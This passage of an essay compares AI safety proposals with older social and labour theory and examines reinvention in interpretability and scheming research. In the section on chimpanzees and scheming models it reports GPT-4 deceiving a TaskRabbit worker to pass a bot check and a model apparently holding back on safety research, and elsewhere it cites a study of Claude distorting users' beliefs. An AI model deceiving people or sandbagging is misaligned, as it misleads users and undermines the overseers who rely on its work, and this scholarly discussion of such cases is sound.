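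The rules for what AI may refuse are the best candidate for a new recommendation, although their content is old. German law has forbidden soldiers since 1956 to obey an order that would make them commit a crime. Earlier advice to refuse, from La Boétie onwards, was always addressed to the people who would do the refusing, and each of them had to find the courage, because weapons could not be designed to refuse. A developer can now try to build refusal into millions of copies of a model, so citizens would need to ask who writes the rules, a question that older writings on disobedience rarely discuss.

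### Speed limits and control over computing power

In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich claimed that once some vehicle in a society went faster than about 15 miles an hour, people began to lose more time to traffic and the gains became less equal. He wanted a low speed limit for everyone, to stop people becoming dependent on a technology. Amodei wants a "speed limit" on how quickly AI can improve AI, so that safety work can keep up. His limit would not prevent dependence, since a company could obey it and still replace its whole staff with AI.

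Anthropic has already tried a weak form of this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Work on safety and security is exempt. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

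Suppose AI's abilities double every four months, each doubling takes one new model, and each wait delays the next doubling by its full length. Abilities would then grow eightfold in a year with no wait, about 6.5-fold with 14-day waits, fourfold with 60-day waits and 3.3-fold with 90-day waits. The waits would slow growth by less than this, because engineers and older models would keep working during them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, or about a year and a half at 90 days each.

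Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei answers that governments should regulate the industry, and in June had suggested the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, as a model, but the companies are drafting much of the plan.

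The usual precedent for a voluntary pause is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) invokes it as a precedent for a new series of meetings on AI and weapons. Biologists had suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and at Asilomar they agreed on safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the fears faded. The pause held, but it covered a small field in which public money paid for most of the research and biologists did not have to answer to shareholders.

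Control over computing power would make a pause easier to enforce, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium, and the Soviet Union refused. Later inspections and treaties were more successful. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Limiting AI by controlling chips is harder than limiting nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, because engineers keep finding methods that need less computing for the same result, while a bomb still needs roughly as much uranium as it always has.

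AI researchers also disagree about who should have access to powerful chips. Amodei supports bills to tighten export controls on them. Drago and Laine want them to become cheap enough for ordinary households, because they think an authority with sole control of AI would no longer need anyone's consent. Illich would probably have agreed with them in opposing a single authority, but he would also have been concerned about how much electricity the chips used.

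### Measuring people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several numbers for governments and researchers to track. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure the share of widely read and watched material that people still make, and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they would track the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow them.

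They acknowledge that these systems lack an outside reference point, so nobody knows what score would count as safe. Some of the numbers could also mislead. For example, tax law was too complex for most taxpayers long before AI. And people who do a smaller share of the work have not necessarily lost their leverage, since a few essential workers can still bring everything to a halt.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain on one attempt at measurement. In "Who's in Charge?" (2026), they examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on ratings would be slow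 to notice the problem. But the study is about AI's effects on individuals, and shows little about whether institutions still need people.

A strike directly measures how much a country depends on a group's work. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped work, both at home and in their jobs. Schools and fish factories closed or ran at half strength, and fathers took their children to the office. After that, it was rather hard to dispute how much the country depended on women's work. Parliament passed a law on equal rights the next year.

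Winner's proposal to unplug machines would help measure how much people depend on them. Hospitals already practise working without their computers in case the network fails. A ministry that switched off its AI for a week each year would learn which decisions its staff could still make, and voters could ask to see the results. The test would be expensive, but its results would be harder to misread than AI's share of GDP.

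### Acting while people are still needed

Duvenaud told Wiblin that people need much better ways of governing, forecasting and coordinating before it becomes obvious that human judgement adds nothing and they lose their actual power. Drago and Laine's proposed early ban on AI ownership follows the same reasoning, that a group should bargain while it still has something to bargain with.

In 1960, the dockers' union on the American west coast foresaw that machinery would eliminate most dock jobs, and it bargained while it could still close every port from San Diego to Seattle. It gave up its restrictions on labour-saving methods, and in return employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Containers arrived soon afterwards and the workforce shrank greatly, but the remaining dockers became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.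 The agreement did much less for casual workers, who had fewer rights in the union, or for the young men whom the ports never hired.

In November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund that politicians could invest but not spend. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend, however, rests on an ordinary law. In 2016 the governor cut it by half to help close a deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Politicians still have not spent the fund's protected capital. A fairly plain lesson for anyone designing a fund of AI shares is to put the payments in the constitution too, and to do it early.

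The advice to act early is therefore older than AI, but the dockers and the Alaskans could recover from some mistakes. A docker's son could find other work, and Alaska's voters could replace their governor, as in effect they did in 2018. If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary at about the same time, people would have fewer ways to renegotiate a bad deal.

### Organising and conflict

Duvenaud also told Wiblin that better institutions are an uncontroversial goal because nobody is against them. That is true of the general goal, but nearly every specific improvement has opponents. Mill owners, for example, opposed the ten-hour day. The older writers spent much of their effort on who these opponents were and how to defeat them. In Polanyi's account, protective laws came from groups that fought for them, and Meade listed trade union action among his remedies. Kulveit and colleagues mention tools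 for collective bargaining in a single line, and Duvenaud treats activism mostly as the means of influence left to people who have lost their economic role.

Sweden's experience shows both what organising can win and how opponents respond. In 1976 the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares each year, worth a fifth of their profits, to union-controlled funds. Within a few decades the funds would have owned most of Swedish industry. Employers campaigned hard against the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a new government abolished it after the 1991 election, when the funds held only a few per cent of the stock market. Because the original plan would have transferred real power, it met more resistance than a basic income might. The Next System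 Project's *Who owns the robots* makes the related point that a basic income would give all citizens a share of the economy's proceeds but no say in running it.

Norwegian metalworkers asked for less and kept what they won. In the early 1970s their union hired the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to help members study the systems that managers were introducing. Agreements from 1974 and 1975 gave workers the right to information about new computer systems and to representatives who specialised in them, and a 1977 law extended some of these rights nationwide. The agreements put Winner's advice about choosing technologies into practice at the level of a single factory. Few AI safety proposals give workers a say in whether their employer buys a system that would replace them. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees complain that the company is making them use AI while it invests in a future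 where it can discard them more easily.

AI researchers have a reason to avoid open conflict. Their request to the US government had 1,224 signatures and the companies' endorsement. A demand that named opponents would have attracted fewer signatures and probably lost the endorsement. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, though by one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, they included about one in ten of Anthropic's employees and one in thirty of OpenAI's.

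AI researchers could put pressure on their employers by refusing to work, because AI companies still depend on them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The 2026 letter warns that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, a walkout by AI researchers would lose most of its force, perhaps sooner than a walkout by nurses or electricians would.

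## Whether different conclusions excuse reinvention

Most of what AI safety researchers recommend adapts older advice, and some of it repeats that advice. A researcher can admit this and still feel that the critics have missed the point. In 1909, Weber wasn't addressing the decisions that AI companies now face. If somebody starts from an idea like his and reaches advice that he never gave, perhaps it doesn't matter much who had the idea first.

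### The argument and who makes it

Set out in full, the defence has four premises:

1. Ideas are tools, and people should judge a tool by what they can do with it.
2. Earlier theorists made their tools for other questions. Weber asked how anyone could stay free among so many officials, and Polanyi asked why the market society of the nineteenth century had collapsed.
3. Safety researchers reworked these ideas to ask about AI, and arrived at different advice.
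4. Reworking an idea is worthwhile if it leads to different advice.

The conclusion is that the reworking was worthwhile, however old the ideas were.

Hardly anyone has argued this openly about structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues imply it when they answer critics by pointing to what AI would change, without disputing that the pattern is old. People have argued it more openly about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that safety researchers kept reinventing and renaming other people's work. One reader replied that reinvention is valuable because putting an old idea in a new way can reveal consequences that people had missed. In another online discussion, somebody said that scientists reinvent ideas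 all the time and often explain them better the second time. Casper accepted that reframing can help but saw no sign that it had helped in the cases he had listed. He objected mainly to the confused and redundant research that he thought the reinvented ideas had started, rather than to missing citations.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Different advice need not be good advice, and a researcher who had misread Weber would probably give different advice too. The premise becomes plausible if "different" means "better", but then the defender has to show that the new advice is better.

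Critics usually think researchers should have read Weber before reworking his ideas, which might have led them to the same advice a year earlier. Even the improved version of the defense doesn't address this, because it only compares reworking an old idea with leaving it alone.

The best argument for not reading earlier theory first is that it can do harm. Many Marxists never asked whether capitalism could run without workers, because they thought Marx had settled the matter. Someone who had never read *Capital* would not have had that assumption to unlearn. But *Inhuman Power* does ask the question, and its three authors knew Marx very well.

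A simpler defence is that restating an idea in a field's own language gets people in that field to use it, even if the conclusions are the same. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that he had been trying to make a version of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s argument for a while "with little success", and welcomed a good paper on it. Machine learning researchers who would never have picked up a book by Weber did read the paper. That is a good reason to have written it, but not a reason to leave Weber out, since a restatement normally credits its source.

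### When somebody had already drawn the conclusions

Critics can answer that the supposedly different conclusions are old as well. Wiener urged a trade union in 1949 to act before automation arrived, and Meade recommended spreading the ownership of machines in 1964. Where the critics are right, safety researchers can't claim the conclusion as their own, but having been reached earlier doesn't make it false or useless.

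A reinvented method can still be useful, as a case from medical research shows. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published Mary Tai's method for measuring the total area under a patient's blood sugar curve. She divided the area into strips with sloping tops, added them up, and called this "Tai's model". Readers wrote in to point out that it was the trapezium rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Babylonian astronomers had used a version of it to follow Jupiter before 50 BC. The method wasn't new, but it gave the right areas, and other researchers went on citing her paper for decades. Still, a colleague who knew calculus could quickly have saved her the work of reinventing it.

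Meade was thinking about automation in general, and if he and Anthropic reached similar advice six decades apart, that counts slightly in the advice's favour. Older work counts against a conclusion when it contains a reason to reject that conclusion, such as a failed trial or a forecast that didn't come true. For example, Sweden's abolition of its wealth tax is a better objection to taxing the owners of AI than Meade having had the idea first.

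Different advice doesn't settle the question of credit either, because a citation records who had a premise first, whatever somebody later does with it. Interpretability researchers use a technique called activation patching, copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that a popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two groups, one of them led by Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Later discoveries made with the technique don't change who used it first. Researchers who honestly rediscover an idea aren't to blame for not knowing about a precedent, but they lose that excuse once somebody points it out.

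### Rediscovery as confirmation

Another defence is that an idea is more likely to be true if sociologists and AI researchers reached it separately. This works only where the two groups agree, so a defender can also use the defence from different conclusions, but not for the same claim.

The groups' agreement is stronger evidence if they worked separately. Suppose that a careful thinker has a 60% chance of arriving at an idea if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that a reader initially gives the idea even odds of being true. One thinker who arrives at it raises the probability to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If there was a 50% chance that the second thinker absorbed the idea from the first, the two together raise the probability only to 80%. If that chance was 90%, they raise it to about 76%, barely more than the first thinker alone.

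Samuel Butler expanded his 1863 letter about machines taking over into part of a novel, *Erewhon*, in 1872. Alan Turing ended a 1951 lecture by saying that we should expect machines to take control in the way Butler described. Stuart Russell discusses both men in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he and Andrew Critch then wrote the 2023 catalogue of risks that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Someone at the end of this chain could easily hold a version of Butler's idea without having read him. The sociology of the state reached *Gradual Disempowerment* more directly, through Tilly and Giddens, and Mowshowitz's remark shows that the thesis was already circulating in AI safety. The chain from Butler mainly passed on the general fear of losing control to machines. The more specific argument about institutions that no longer need people may have arisen at least partly independently.

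People who have never influenced one another can still make the same mistake. Stories about servants who turn on their makers, such as the golem, are much older than computers, and two writers may agree because they share the fear in those stories. Agreement also confirms only what both parties examined. Weber and Ellul can support the claim that institutions drift away from the people in them, but not the claim that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, because neither of them studied that question.

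Deliberate checking is better evidence than rediscovery, but AI safety researchers seem to do little of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which had any independent verification. The sample was small and had only one coder, but the statistical upper limit on the share of papers with independent verification was 27.8%, so the practice is probably uncommon.

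### What reinvention cost in interpretability

The best-documented case of reinvention in AI safety concerns method, not social theory. Researchers who study language had been looking inside neural networks since about 2016. They started a popular workshop in 2018, and their main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of what followed, agree that his approach was new for image models. Most interpretability work on images highlighted the pixels that mattered to a model's answer, whereas Olah's group tried to work out what the neurons and their connections computed.

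In 2021 members of this group, by then at Anthropic, began studying language models, which other researchers had been studying with similar goals for years. Until mid-2023 mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publishing at all, because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers therefore didn't know the new community existed. When they found out, several complained in public, including Jacob Andreas, who joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

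Probing is one example of what the newcomers missed. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal state to find out whether the state contains information such as a word's part of speech. By 2019 language researchers had noticed that, in badly designed experiments, probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines, simpler probes, and experiments that altered the internal state to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Mechanistic researchers later adopted probes too, along with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms apply to these methods too, and that recent proposals to test them by intervening in the network resemble what language researchers had already done. The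 reading in popular tutorials often began in 2021 or 2022, which made the earlier work easier to miss.

A capable person can reinvent a probe in a week, but it took a community several years to learn how probes mislead people, so losing that knowledge is the greater loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains at least one similar slip, since it cites Paglayan on schools but leaves out her point about obedience.

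Nobody has measured how much time reinvention wasted. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints, some from people whose work the newcomers had ignored. A reader of Casper's post listed duplicated work, poorly chosen directions and less exchange of ideas as likely consequences. The reader's possible example was causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a neural network. The method looked close to earlier work by Geiger and two colleagues, but the reader admitted to not having checked closely. On another forum, somebody guessed that AI safety researchers could have understood predictive systems several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

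The newcomers also contributed a lot. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, which went beyond earlier studies of single components. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular and with much of the money and enthusiasm that followed.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that when language researchers accused mechanistic researchers of rediscovery, the mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This is the defence from different conclusions, and it can be partly checked against results. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, reports that researchers' maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical work such as detecting lies, though it adds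 that the field is starting to feel exciting again. The deeper insight used to justify starting afresh has therefore been slow to arrive on practical tasks. New methods often disappoint, however, so these results don't prove that ignoring older work was the cause.

### The argument from urgency

Many safety researchers would say they have no time for a long literature search. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares three months of work on the most advanced AI to three years anywhere else. People who expect superhuman AI within a few years don't want to spend months waiting for reviewers. In 2023 David Krueger, who later helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everybody they wanted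 to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

Urgency is a fair reason to skip a slow journal, but a weaker reason to skip reading the literature. Suppose a literature search takes two weeks and has a one in five chance of saving six months of duplicated work. On average it saves about five weeks, more than the two it takes, so a person in a hurry should do it. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance fell below one in thirteen. Urgency doesn't change that threshold, because it raises the value of the time saved as well as the time spent searching.

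Transformer also describes two problems besides wasted time. A small group of friends and colleagues may mistake agreement for truth, and outsiders have less reason to trust the group's conclusions. Both matter for structural risk because most remedies would need support from legislators and voters outside the AI safety field.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

In the 1960s two American researchers, Allen and Beatrix Gardner, raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that an ape could combine words. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that his longest "sentence" was sixteen signs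 asking for an orange. After Terrace published this, funding for such research collapsed.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research on AI scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend, was repeating these mistakes. They found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described their results in exaggerated terms. In one famous story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but people who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and reported that it did, which may show only that models follow instructions.

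They also point out that most of these papers came from a small, close-knit group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and they warn of "groupthink". They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

This problem differs from the one in interpretability. The complaint against scheming researchers is that they repeated another field's errors about evidence, which they could have learned about from its history, not that they rediscovered ape language. It is hard to know whether reading that history would have helped. Psychologists knew about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner, and the same effect still misled ape researchers sixty years later.

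The criticism fits later work less well. For example, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research came from matched tasks, the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

### Joint papers and citation studies

Interpretability researchers have done the most to repair the damage. Casper, the critic, and Geiger, one of the researchers whose work safety researchers had supposedly overlooked, both helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several safety groups and universities. They now share a research agenda with the people they might have complained about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, credits probes and related methods to the wider language-processing and representation-learning communities,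 and adds that these methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis.

The closest evidence on safety researchers' contact with social thought comes from studies of AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as biased decisions, and draw more on critical theory and the sociology of technology than safety researchers do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields, and the top 5% lay on about 88%.

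The 83.1% is well above what chance would produce, but the figures for the best-connected authors are less striking than they look. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, and the top 5% on 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together. The study also measures co-authorship, and a safety researcher could regularly read and cite ethics papers without writing one with an ethicist.

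Insularity is common in other fields too. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) studied biologists who simulate many interacting individuals and found that 86% of citations to ecology papers came from other ecology papers, and 84% of citations to epidemiology papers came from other epidemiology papers. Citations and co-authorship are different measures, so these numbers can't show which field is more closed.

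Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They warn that when two groups merely tolerate each other, one tends to "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. But they also found that the two sets of papers grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. Both groups worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some of the growing similarity may arise because researchers increasingly write with AI, which makes their prose more uniform. Some differences remain large; for example, ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do.

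The rediscovery charge is about how often safety researchers cite Weber, Polanyi or any other social theorist, and neither study counts this. Similar vocabulary wouldn't settle the charge, since people can pick up a tradition's words without its arguments.

AI safety researchers now have more places to meet scholars from other fields. In July 2025 Duvenaud, Kulveit and others held a workshop in Vancouver on whether a civilisation with advanced AI could settle into any good equilibrium, with philosophers among the speakers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI runs conferences for both the safety and ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller praise it, but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like some conference tracks and workshops to require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together,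 and mixed panels to review them.
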